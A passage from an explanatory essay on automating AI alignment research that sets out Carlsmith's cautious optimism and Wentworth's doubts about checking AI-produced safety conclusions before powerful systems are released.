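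Corrections might also come too late. Researchers can still change course after a journal retracts a false cancer paper, even if the retraction takes years. Much research on making AI more capable is similarly forgiving. As Carlsmith points out, a company loses time and money on a failed training run and tries again. But a false conclusion that a powerful system is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error.

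Carlsmith still thinks companies should try hard to automate alignment research. Businesses will also want reliable AI research in biology and other sciences, so they have good reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If so, the early stages would depend mostly on experiments, where the paper mill precedent is weaker. Wentworth would probably find this less reassuring, because he thinks the most important research concerns systems far more capable than any that exist, and nobody can safely build one to check the answer.
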